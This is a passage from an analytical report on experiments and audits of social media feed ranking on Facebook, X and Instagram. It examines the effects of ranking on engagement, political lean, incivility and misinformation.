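| Raise bridging posts, lower toxic ones | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
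| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Average daily use | about 5.5 | about 3.0 | about 1.8 |

Seven of the fifteen changes pass the 5 percent threshold. Three are falls on Facebook, for Challenging Stereotypes, Add News and the design that also lowered toxic posts. Three are on X, with rises for Challenging Stereotypes and the toxicity design and a fall for Diverse Approval. The seventh is a fall on Reddit for the toxicity design.

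The paper's main result is a fall of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.32 on X. It presents these as averages over all five designs, but they match the figures it gives for the two reordering designs alone to within a thousandth of a minute. A plain average of all five gives −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The main figures therefore probably describe only the two designs that left the inventory unchanged. Those two are the better test of the companies' ranking, because they change only the order.

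The claim in the paper's subtitle, less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits X better than the other two platforms. Across all three, the two reordering designs lowered use by about 0.19 minutes a day, or 2 percent, a change too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

People stayed longer on X and also did more there. Recorded actions rose by about a fifth under the two reordering designs and by nearly two-fifths under Challenging Stereotypes, although people with that feed reported worse experiences on social media than the control group did. The survey asked about each platform separately, but the reported index combines the answers for all three, so the bad experiences may have happened on another platform. If they happened on X, this is the situation in Kleinberg's model, in which people use a service more and get less out of it.

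Diverse Approval was the only design that chose posts because they were supposed to be engaging, yet it cut time on X by about a sixth. The language model predicted what an average Republican and an average Democrat would like, and the team did not systematically check its predictions. A particular X user may have little in common with either.

### Hiding toxic posts

An earlier experiment points the other way. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2022) hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. This is the best evidence that hostility holds attention, because the researchers tested the effect directly by removing toxic content.

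Two of its four authors, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Mateusz Stalinski, also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which moving toxic posts down the feed on X had the opposite effect. The two treatments differ in ways that could matter. Hiding a post leaves a user with less to read, and hiding a rude comment can remove the middle of a conversation. Moving a post down keeps it available to anyone who scrolls far enough, and the later experiment also moved friendlier posts to the top. The same treatment might then lose people on one site and keep them on another, as it did on Facebook and X.

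The hiding experiment also took place earlier, before Elon Musk's changes to Twitter had had much time to take effect. By late 2024, X may have been showing more hostility than it needed to keep its users. The audit by Epstein and colleagues that autumn fits this idea. It found that X promoted posts at odds with the values of Democrats, and 62 percent of the participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were Democrats or leaned that way. A feed adjusted toward their values could have kept them on X longer while boring other people. This doesn't prove that X changed, because no one ran the same treatment in both years.

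### What a longer visit implies

Ranking bridging posts higher and toxic posts lower increased daily time on X by about 16 percent in this sample. So either X is trying to maximize time spent and its ranking falls short, or X is aiming for something else.

It would not be surprising if X's ranking fell short of maximizing engagement, since X scores posts one at a time and its staff compare only the versions they have thought to try. Stray's team started from a theory about conflict, and people who compare small changes to weights may not have thought of the ranking it produced.

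There is also good reason to think that X aims at something else. Twitter's 2023 formula added up predicted actions, giving the largest positive weights to replies and profile visits. The rise in recorded actions does not establish what X aims at either, because the researchers counted every action equally. If a new order leads a user to give twelve more likes a week and write one fewer reply, she takes eleven more actions. But with the 2023 weights, the likes add 6 points and the missing reply subtracts 13.5, so her engagement has fallen by Twitter's formula. Outsiders do not know the weights X was using in the winter of 2024–25, so they cannot repeat this calculation for the real data.

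Other explanations concern the measurement rather than X's ranking. The extension worked only on desktop and laptop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. If someone who spent ten minutes a day on X on a phone and three on a laptop moved two of the phone minutes to the laptop, that would count as a gain for the new order, although their total time on X had not changed. X also tunes its feed for all users at once, and the best order for someone on a phone in a queue may not be the best for someone on a laptop at a desk.

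The gain on X is small in absolute terms, about 19 seconds a day for the two reordering designs together, but the averages include people who hardly used X. If a third of the participants used it, the typical user spent about nine minutes a day there and gained about one minute, which a company would notice.

Stray's team argues that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a feed, so a six-month experiment should show the lasting effect. A company that judges its versions after two weeks could have rejected a calmer feed because it looked worse at first. Or the company may have measured for a year and learned something that six months cannot show. On Facebook, too, the fall in use might reverse or deepen over a longer period.

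Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has reached the point where it can't make improvements for society without losing business. The evidence supports this for X on desktop computers that winter. X has since rebuilt its ranker and lowered the reply weight, so it may no longer be able to make such improvements without losing business.

### How much the order is worth

The reordering experiments also give a rough idea of how much a company's ranking contributes. Researchers ordered posts by qualities of the text, without predicting engagement. This moved the average post by about 30 percent of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. A random shuffle would move it by about a third of the list, or nearly 17 places. The researchers in effect discarded the order that Facebook and X had chosen for those posts, though the companies still decided which posts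 were in the list.

Replacing Facebook's ranking with the researchers' reduced time spent on the desktop site by 5 to 7 percent. The company's ranking was evidently better at keeping people on the site, as expected if it maximizes engagement, but most of the time people spent there depended on which posts were available to rank, and on friends, habit and boredom. Facebook could apparently have reduced insults and outrage substantially and kept more than 90 percent of the use.

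Those last few percent can matter to the company. Recorded actions on Facebook fell by about 6 percent under the same two designs. A drop of that size would probably have failed Zuckerberg's 2020 condition for giving reshares a smaller role, that interactions not fall materially.

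## The political lean of Twitter and X

Researchers could predict from the goal of maximizing engagement that people would use a site less when its feed was rearranged, but they cannot predict from it which party a feed will favour, because X's formula treats left and right alike. Researchers have nevertheless measured an advantage for one side several times, usually the right, and they disagree about its cause.

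### Twitter's long-running control group

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of accounts on the chronological feed so that staff could compare the two. A comparison group of 4 percent got the ranked feed, like nearly everyone else. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used these groups to measure how ranking changed politicians' reach. The chronological group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. All six researchers had worked for Twitter, five as employees and Hardt as a paid consultant.

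The team studied 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany from 1 April to 15 August 2020. A user counted as having seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each party and each day, the team compared the share of ranked-feed users who saw at least one of the party's posts with the share of chronological-feed users who did. Amplification was the percentage by which the first share exceeded the second.

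Ranking increased every party's reach, in some cases to more than three times its reach in the chronological feed. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where the Conservatives' reach rose by 167 percent and the Liberals' by 43 percent. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176 percent and Labour 112 percent.

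If Canada's Liberals and Conservatives had reached equally many users on the chronological feed, ranking would have given the Conservatives almost 1.9 times the Liberals' reach (2.67/1.43). In the United Kingdom, the ratio would have been 1.3. These ratios partly depend on how many users each party reached without ranking, because a party that already reaches half of all users cannot more than double its reach. Governing parties may have less room to grow, since ministers attract attention anyway. The team repeated the analysis for Canada and the United Kingdom without top government officials and got similar results. It also found no consistent advantage for governing or opposition parties.

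Where far-left or far-right parties held many seats, as VOX did in Spain and the AfD and Die Linke did in Germany, ranking generally amplified them less than it amplified moderate parties. This counts against the idea that engagement ranking always favours the extremes, at least for posts by elected politicians.

The team also studied about 100 million tweets that linked to American news articles, and sorted the outlets by two independent ratings of political bias. Under the AllSides ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained slightly more than the partisan left. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left gained least, at 10.5 percent, and the other groups differed little. The right's advantage was smaller in news than in party politics, and it depended partly on the rating system.

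### Parties gained differently, but politicians did not

The right's advantage disappeared when the team compared individual politicians. Ranking increased some politicians' reach by as much as 400 percent and reduced others', but an individual's gain had no statistically significant association with party.

The two results can both be true because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's daily reach from 100 users to 200. On the chronological feed, no user sees both politicians of the same party, so each party reaches 200 users. On the ranked feed, party A's two politicians reach the same 200 users, while party B's two reach 400 different users between them. Party A's amplification is zero and party B's is 100 percent, although each politician's reach doubled.

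The right's advantage may therefore mean that ranking spread its politicians' posts across more people, without favouring the average right-wing politician. A hidden boost for right-wing accounts should also show up in the individual figures, but those figures varied so much that a moderate boost might have been missed.

Huszár's team could not say what caused the gap, but suggested that parties use Twitter differently. The chronological group also saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared, so the comparison probably understates the effect of ranking. Twitter wrote in a blog post that the study identified what was happening, but that explaining why was much harder. The company considered amplification a problem if it came from the algorithm's design rather than from how people interacted with it.

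In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of users' behaviour on a feed's political lean from the effect of the company's choices. Suppose a typical post by party A has a 3 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply, while party B's has 1.5 percent and 0.5 percent. With Twitter's 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, party A scores 0.042 and party B 0.075. If staff lowered the reply weight to 1, party A would lead by 0.017 to 0.0125. Users behave the same way in both cases, and the choice of weight can favour a party even if no one at the company is thinking about parties.

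### Switching the ranked feed on and off in 2023

Huszár's data show reach, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested that in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. The team recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76 percent were using the default ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85 percent of them reported keeping to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

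Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model labelled the posts by political side and type of account. The table gives each category's average share of the posts in each feed.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
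| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| From liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| From all news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in users' ranked feeds than in the same users' unranked feeds, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. The ranked feeds had 58 percent fewer posts from news outlets and 27 percent more from political activists. Posts in the ranked feeds averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the unranked feeds. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in the ranked feeds, so those feeds leaned right only in comparison with the unranked ones.

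The next table compares four groups at the end of the experiment. Its columns show which feed participants used before the experiment and which feed the researchers assigned them.

| | Chronological, stayed | Chronological, switched to ranked | Ranked, stayed | Ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Chose priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
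| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning on algorithmic ranking raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD, as expected if the algorithm maximizes engagement. It also moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 SD in the conservative direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect could be much smaller or considerably larger. Party identification and affective polarization did not change. Democrats' views hardly moved, so the change in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

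Turning ranking off did not reverse any of this. Attitudes moved by 0.017 SD, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The group that began on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other, so the study would almost certainly have detected a reversal of 0.12 SD. Engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which was not significant at the 5 percent level.

### Why the effect did not reverse

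Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people came to follow. Someone who switches to the ranked feed sees posts by activists she does not follow, likes some of the posts and follows their authors. If she later returns to the chronological feed, the order changes and strangers' posts disappear, but she still follows the activists she found through the ranked feed.

The data on followed accounts support this. Among people who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. The increase in followed activists came entirely from conservative ones. At the end of the experiment, conservative accounts' posts were 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed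 than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

These results come from small samples. Only 556 people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names, and fewer ran the extension. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news than the other starting group. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the result. But people who dislike having a company choose their posts may also respond differently to a ranked feed, and the researchers acknowledge they could not rule this out.

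The second table fits their explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held about the same views as those who had used it throughout. Only the group that began and stayed on the chronological feed stood out. However, the ranked feed had been the default since 2016, so many people in that group had probably used it before. If following accounts has lasting effects, that earlier use should still have had some effect. The change of owner in October 2022 might explain why the 2023 ranking had an additional effect, but the experiment did not test this.

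If the explanation is right, audits that use the chronological feed as their baseline underestimate the total effect of ranking, because that feed already includes accounts that users found through the ranked feed. Experiments that only switch ranking off would also miss part of the effect. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as a reason why Meta's experiments during the 2020 election found no change in political attitudes.

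### What the accounts that gained were doing

An engagement ranker could favour the right without using any political information if right-leaning accounts behaved in ways that drew more reactions. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility with the February 2023 feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected. Most participants leaned left, so Efstratiou's team matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. The team classified accounts by their followers, so an account followed mainly by right-leaning participants counted as right-leaning.

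Right-leaning accounts reached more participants in the ranked feeds than in the chronological feeds, and left-leaning accounts reached fewer. This held for Democrats, Republicans and independents. But the accounts that gained the most differed from those that lost the most in more than politics. Elon Musk's account gained the most, followed by political commentators and provocateurs such as the Hodgetwins and Jack Posobiec. The Onion, the Associated Press, the *New York Times*, BBC World and Netflix lost the most.

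The researchers then used a regression, which estimates how much each trait matters among otherwise similar accounts. They had a language model judge whether each post was "agitating", meaning that it stirred up conflict. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained reach. On average, 30 percent of right-leaning accounts' posts were agitating, compared with 22 percent for left-leaning accounts and 12 percent for neutral ones. Political posts were about equally common on the left and the right, and accounts that posted more of them lost reach. Paying for verification had no detectable effect on reach.

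The largest positive effect was for accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted since buying the company. Musk interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected by chance, and with 28 left-leaning accounts, about half as many as expected.

After accounting for these traits, the researchers found that right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones. They conclude that the right benefited from what its accounts did and from Musk's attention, and not necessarily from its politics. But left-leaning accounts still lost reach relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments, so a left-leaning account apparently did worse than a right-leaning one that posted similar material and had the same relationship with Musk.

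Adjusting for Musk's attention is also odd. If his replies increased an account's reach and he mostly replied to the right, his behaviour was one of the ways the platform favoured the right, and adjusting for it hides that. Reach could also have caused the replies, because Musk may have replied to accounts that the ranker was already showing to many people, including him. The model's label for agitating posts is rough, too. Its agreement with the one researcher who checked 200 posts was moderate. The whole regression explains about a quarter of the variation between accounts.

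Even so, the finding on agitating posts gives the engagement explanation some support. It is consistent with the audits that measured anger and toxicity directly, and agitation is a trait that could give one party an advantage under a formula that treats both parties the same.

### Links and news outlets

In the same regression, accounts that posted more links to other websites lost reach. Gauthier and colleagues saw the related drop in news outlets' posts a few months later. An engagement ranker could produce this without a special rule, since a reader who leaves to read an article is less likely to come back and like or reply to the post. Efstratiou's team suggests that the algorithm may have been optimizing to keep people on the site. Staff may instead have added a demotion for links, and neither study's data can show which happened. The drop predates Musk, since a 2021 audit by Jack Bandy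 and Nicholas Diakopoulos had already found fewer links in Twitter's ranked feed.

Because many news outlets lean left, demoting them could tilt a feed to the right. Gauthier's averages allow a rough check. In the chronological feeds, news outlets supplied 27 percent of the liberal posts and 22 percent of the conservative ones, and ranking cut both by more than half. Ranking also raised the conservative share of posts with a political side from 31.3 to about 34.1 percent, an increase of 2.8 points. Excluding news outlets' posts from both feeds, the conservative share rises from 32.7 to 35.0 percent, or by about 2.4 points. The loss of news outlets therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the shift, and mainly changed who supplied users' political posts.

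### The owner's decisions

In February 2023, four months after Musk bought Twitter, Platformer reported a boost to his posts, which he denied. Efstratiou and colleagues analysed feeds from the same month. Of the 376 matched participants, 94 saw a post by Musk in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one, a gain of 85. The next largest gain for any account was 39. The US president's official account, second to Musk in both feeds, reached 74 participants in the chronological feed and 68 in the ranked one.

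Musk's was also the account that most participants followed, so a feed ranked by engagement could be expected to show his posts widely. Because the feeds were not recorded before February, they cannot show whether his reach jumped after a change in the code. The code that Twitter published that March contained markers for posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans, which Efstratiou and colleagues think were probably for testing and monitoring. Such markers do not raise a post's score, but they let staff see how a new version of the code would affect Musk's reach, and staff could reject versions that lowered it.

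In July 2024, Musk publicly endorsed Donald Trump for president. In a working paper that year, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic reported that the visibility of posts on X changed abruptly that month, in a way that suggested a bias in the algorithm. The timing makes the claim plausible but hard to test, because the attempt on Trump's life and Biden's withdrawal from the race came in the same month. Both events changed what people wanted to read and share, and a feed that ranks posts by engagement would have shown more posts about them.

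Outsiders could distinguish a boost from a surge of interest by looking at reactions per view. If people become more interested in an account, each viewer should be more likely to react, and views should rise as a result. If staff raise the account's score by hand, the extra views go to people the model predicted would be less interested, so reactions per view should fall. This test is imperfect during a campaign, when both could happen in the same week.

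### Test accounts during three elections

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), Kayla Duskin and others used automated accounts instead of volunteers to audit Twitter's ranking around the American midterm elections of November 2022. According to Efstratiou's team, which shares several members with Duskin's, the ranked feed showed a small but consistent skew toward right-leaning authors.

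Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the presidential election. Thirty followed nobody, and the others followed left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced sets of news outlets and politicians. None liked, replied or clicked, so the only information X had about them was the accounts they followed, the interests chosen at random at sign-up, and details such as age.

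Accounts that followed nobody were shown more right-leaning than left-leaning content. The researchers gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed, which people are more likely to see. Among the 20 accounts that X recommended most, right-leaning ones received 30 percent of this weighted exposure and left-leaning ones 13 percent. Among the top 100, the figures were 31 and 21 percent. When X has no data on a user, it has to rely on what other people respond to, so the default feed may reflect which users were most active on X that autumn. Ye and colleagues also mention a possible hand-set preference, for example for accounts that pay X.

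Partisan test accounts mostly received recommendations from the side they followed. Ye and colleagues compared how often the 50 most recommended accounts appeared for partisan and for balanced test accounts. Some appeared less often for the partisan ones. Among those that appeared more often, the average increase was 37 percent for left-leaning test accounts and 30 percent for right-leaning ones. This resembles a filter bubble, but it is compatible with the American audit of February 2023, in which ranking doubled the share of right-wing political posts that left-leaning users saw, because the two studies used different baselines. Ye's team compared partisan accounts with balanced ones, which measures personalization, while the earlier audit compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. X could adapt its recommendations to each side and still show both sides more right-wing content than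 they would see without ranking.

X showed some accounts, including Musk's, much less often to left-leaning test accounts than to balanced ones. Even if X boosted his posts in late 2024, it did not boost them equally for everyone.

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz 2025) audited X with two accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties from left to right. The audit saved the first 35 posts of each feed every half hour from 3 to 31 January 2025. Audits of real users are complicated by the fact that people may see more of a party because they follow more of its members, and following similar numbers from every party removes that explanation. But parties still differ in how much they post and how strongly people react. The audit therefore also collected the posts of 436 German politicians, which allows a comparison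 between what each party posted and what X showed.

### How much engagement can explain

The right's advantage in 2020 came more than two years before Musk bought Twitter, so his decisions could not have caused it. That year, Twitter's ranking gave the right a large advantage in Canada but no clear one in Germany. Differences between countries in what politicians post and how people respond are a more natural explanation than a political preference built into the system. An engagement ranker would pass those differences on to the feed.

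In Gauthier's 2023 sample, 46 percent of participants were Democrats and 21 percent were Republicans, and liberal posts were more than twice as common as conservative ones in the chronological feeds. A ranker that promoted posts these users tended to agree with would have helped the left. To explain why the algorithm instead favored the right, the engagement explanation needs the stronger assumption that conservative posts drew more reactions per view, possibly including replies from people who disliked them.

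A second comparison in Gauthier's data is consistent with this. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 percent in Democrats' feeds, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent in the feeds of Republicans and independents. The ratio of conservative to liberal posts therefore grew by about 80 percent for Democrats but only about 7 percent for the others. If X had multiplied the reach of all conservative posts by the same factor, the ratio would have grown equally in both groups, so this does not look like a uniform boost for the right.

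Some of the difference could come from strangers' posts, which bring every user's feed closer to what is popular across the platform. But that would have raised the conservative share of Democrats' feeds and should have lowered it in Republicans' feeds, where it instead rose slightly. This leaves some additional advantage for the right, which either replies or a modest boost could explain. Engagement explains Musk's own reach much less convincingly, since his reach grew far more than any other account's while the second most widely seen account lost ground.

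Twitter had the data to settle the question for 2020. Its chronological group saw politicians' posts in time order, so staff could have measured each party's reactions per view without the ranker choosing who saw each post. They could then have calculated how much a ranker based only on engagement would favour each party. Any advantage beyond that would have another cause, such as a hand-set rule or errors in the model's predictions. Huszár and colleagues did not report these rates, and no outside researcher has had access to a comparable group since.

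## Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

In the months around the November 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside researchers compare its ranked feeds with chronological ones. Academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University designed the studies with Meta's researchers, and the first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three describe experiments on users who agreed to take part. The fourth tracks political news links in the feeds of 208 million American adults. Together they test Pariser's idea of the filter bubble, in which ranking by clicks hides opposing views.

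*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that the lead academic authors controlled the analysis and the text, that Meta could not block a result, and that the academics took no payment from the company. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous. But he also wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

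### Three months without ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared randomly chosen users who were given a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with users who kept the ranked one. Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 23,000 took part on Facebook, and the team ran a parallel experiment on Instagram.

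The participants were heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about 21 percent (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). Iyer mistakenly gives the fall as 73 percent, which is how much more time the ranked-feed group spent than the average monthly user.

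People with the chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less. Some of their time went to other apps. Tucker said in an interview for Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people who lost the ranked feed on Facebook used Instagram more. Iyer reports that the chronological group also spent about two more hours on TikTok and five and a half more on YouTube over the three months. The ranked feed therefore drew more engagement than the chronological one, as expected of a feed built to maximize it. The drop in time spent was also much larger than the 5 to 7 percent fall in desktop time on Facebook in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where researchers reordered posts that the company had already selected.

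The table compares the contents of the two feeds on Facebook. A source is a friend, a Page (the public profile of an organization or public figure) or a Group (a community that users join). It counts as like-minded if Facebook's software placed it on the user's side of politics, and as cross-cutting if the software placed it on the other side. The first two rows give published shares, and the chronological figures in the other rows are calculated from the published baseline shares and percentage changes.

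| Share of what users saw | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | What critics expect ranking to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 48.1% | 53.7% | Raise it | Raised it |
| From cross-cutting sources | 18.7% | 20.7% | Lower it | Raised it |
| Political content | 15.6% | 13.5% | Raise it | Lowered it |
| From untrustworthy sources | 4.4% | 2.6% | Raise it | Lowered it |
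| Uncivil content | 1.8% | 3.2% | Raise it | Raised it |

Ranking increased the share of posts from like-minded sources by 12 percent, but it also increased the share from cross-cutting sources by 11 percent, so the first two rows together don't show a filter bubble. Users saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one in both feeds. The shares from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences fell. Ranking for engagement would produce this pattern if people reacted more to committed partisans of either side than to moderates, but the objective of maximizing engagement doesn't imply that they do.

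These shares cover everything a source posts, including holiday photos. But for political posts alone, the paper's supplement shows that ranking reduced users' exposure to content from like-minded sources, as Solomon Messing, who had worked on similar data at Facebook, notes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). That spring, Facebook had cut the points that civic posts earned from expected reshares, which may be one reason.

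Ranking increased uncivil content on Facebook by about three-quarters, which agrees with the audits of Twitter and with the prediction that engagement ranking favours hostility. On Instagram, where uncivil posts were half as common, the chronological feed did not reduce them.

### Emergency rules during the experiment

The ranked feed contained about 41 percent less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the difference to a demotion that Meta applies to sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Ranking for engagement alone would not penalize a source for being untrustworthy. Meta set the demotion by hand, and it may have worked against the weights on reactions and reshares.

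Meta added more rules while the experiment was running. It made 63 "break-glass" changes around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). According to Jackson (2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*), Meta meant these emergency measures to slow the spread of viral content and tighten the moderation of inflammatory posts.

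Bagchi's team used a separate Meta dataset that counts how often users saw links to more than a thousand news sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of these views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24 percent lower. Two independent ratings of the sources gave similar results.

The emergency measures could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 percent on those days, then by a rough calculation such content would have averaged 3.0 percent of the feed without them, instead of 2.6 percent. The ranked feed would then have contained about 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 percent less.

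The true figure could be higher or lower. Bagchi's team counted links to poorly rated news sites, while Guess's team counted any post by users whom Facebook had flagged at least twice. A comparison over time also cannot separate the effect of the new rules from changes in what people posted. If false claims about the election surged in November, as Bagchi and colleagues think possible, the effect of the measures was larger than 24 percent.

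Guess's team replied that it had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, and that readers should not extend the results to other periods, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The team stood by its overall conclusions and had already warned in its paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta told the editor that it had been forthcoming. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the measures, and that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that others cannot replicate.

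The team is right that random assignment still gives a valid comparison between the two feeds people had. But the ranked feed was not Facebook's usual one. If the measures worked as Meta intended, it was calmer than usual, so the experiment probably understates how much hostility Facebook's ordinary ranking added. The experiment also cannot show how engagement ranking affects the spread of misinformation, because staff were actively suppressing it.

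### Removing reshared posts

Reshares had been central to Facebook's objective since 2018. Guess, Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford University led an experiment in which some users saw no reshared posts for three months. Those users clicked and reacted less than the control group and, according to figures Iyer quotes, spent about 5 percent less time on Facebook.

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that removing reshares cut the proportion of political content by nearly 20 percent, the proportion of political news by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 percent. Users also learned less about the news, because reshares had also brought them reliable reporting. Trustworthy sources were more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones, according to Guess.

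The result fits the warnings of Facebook's data scientists that reshares spread misinformation. It fits less well with their warning about angry posts, because Platformer reports that people who saw no reshares saw more uncivil content. Other posts replaced the reshares, and Iyer quotes a rise of 8 percentage points in the share of posts from Groups. If Group discussions were ruder than the reshares they replaced, that would explain the increase in uncivil content, but the published summaries do not show whether they were.

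The balance between like-minded and cross-cutting sources again hardly changed. Without reshares, like-minded sources supplied 51.1 percent of what people saw and cross-cutting sources 19.7 percent, still a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

### Cutting like-minded sources by a third

Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly. They first measured how common like-minded content was for the roughly 231 million American adults who used Facebook at least once a month. Facebook's software predicted each user's politics as a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A Page or Group received the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither.

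From June to September 2020, the median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from like-minded sources, meaning people and pages that shared their politics, and 14.7 percent from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, while 23 percent got less than a quarter. Political posts made up only 6.9 percent of the median user's feed, and news 6.7 percent. Most of the content from like-minded sources was therefore neither political nor news.

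The experiment ran on the same dates as the chronological one, with 23,377 participants. For half of them, Facebook demoted all content from like-minded sources as strongly as it could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. The table shows daily averages. The view counts for cross-cutting and other sources are calculated from the published shares and totals.

| Source | Views, usual ranking | Views, like-minded demoted |
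|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 (53.7%) | 92 (36.2%) |
| Cross-cutting | 55 (20.7%) | 71 (27.9%) |
| Neither | 68 (25.6%) | 92 (35.9%) |
| Total | 267 | 255 |

Participants saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day and 16 more from the other side. Neutral sources supplied more of the replacement posts, since most people follow few political opponents. Uncivil content fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of the feed, and content from repeat spreaders of misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. Both kinds of content therefore came disproportionately from the user's own side, as expected from the combination of agreement and out-group animosity.

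The time people spent on Facebook did not change detectably (−0.02 SD, 95 percent confidence interval −0.050 to 0.004). If Facebook was trying to maximize that time, it could have shown a third less like-minded content and lost almost none of it. However, its formula rewarded interactions, and the experiment did change those. Total clicks, likes, comments and reshares fell for like-minded posts, because people saw fewer of them, and rose for cross-cutting posts.

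The rate of reactions per view moved in the opposite direction, rising for like-minded posts and falling for cross-cutting ones. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that users seek out congenial material even when the feed offers less of it. The ranker could also produce this pattern without any change in users' tastes. Suppose three like-minded posts have a 10, 6 and 2 percent chance of a like, and the demotion leaves only the first on the screen. The average rate rises from 6 to 10 percent. Cross-cutting posts that previously ranked too low to be shown now appear and lower that group's average.

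### The null results on attitudes

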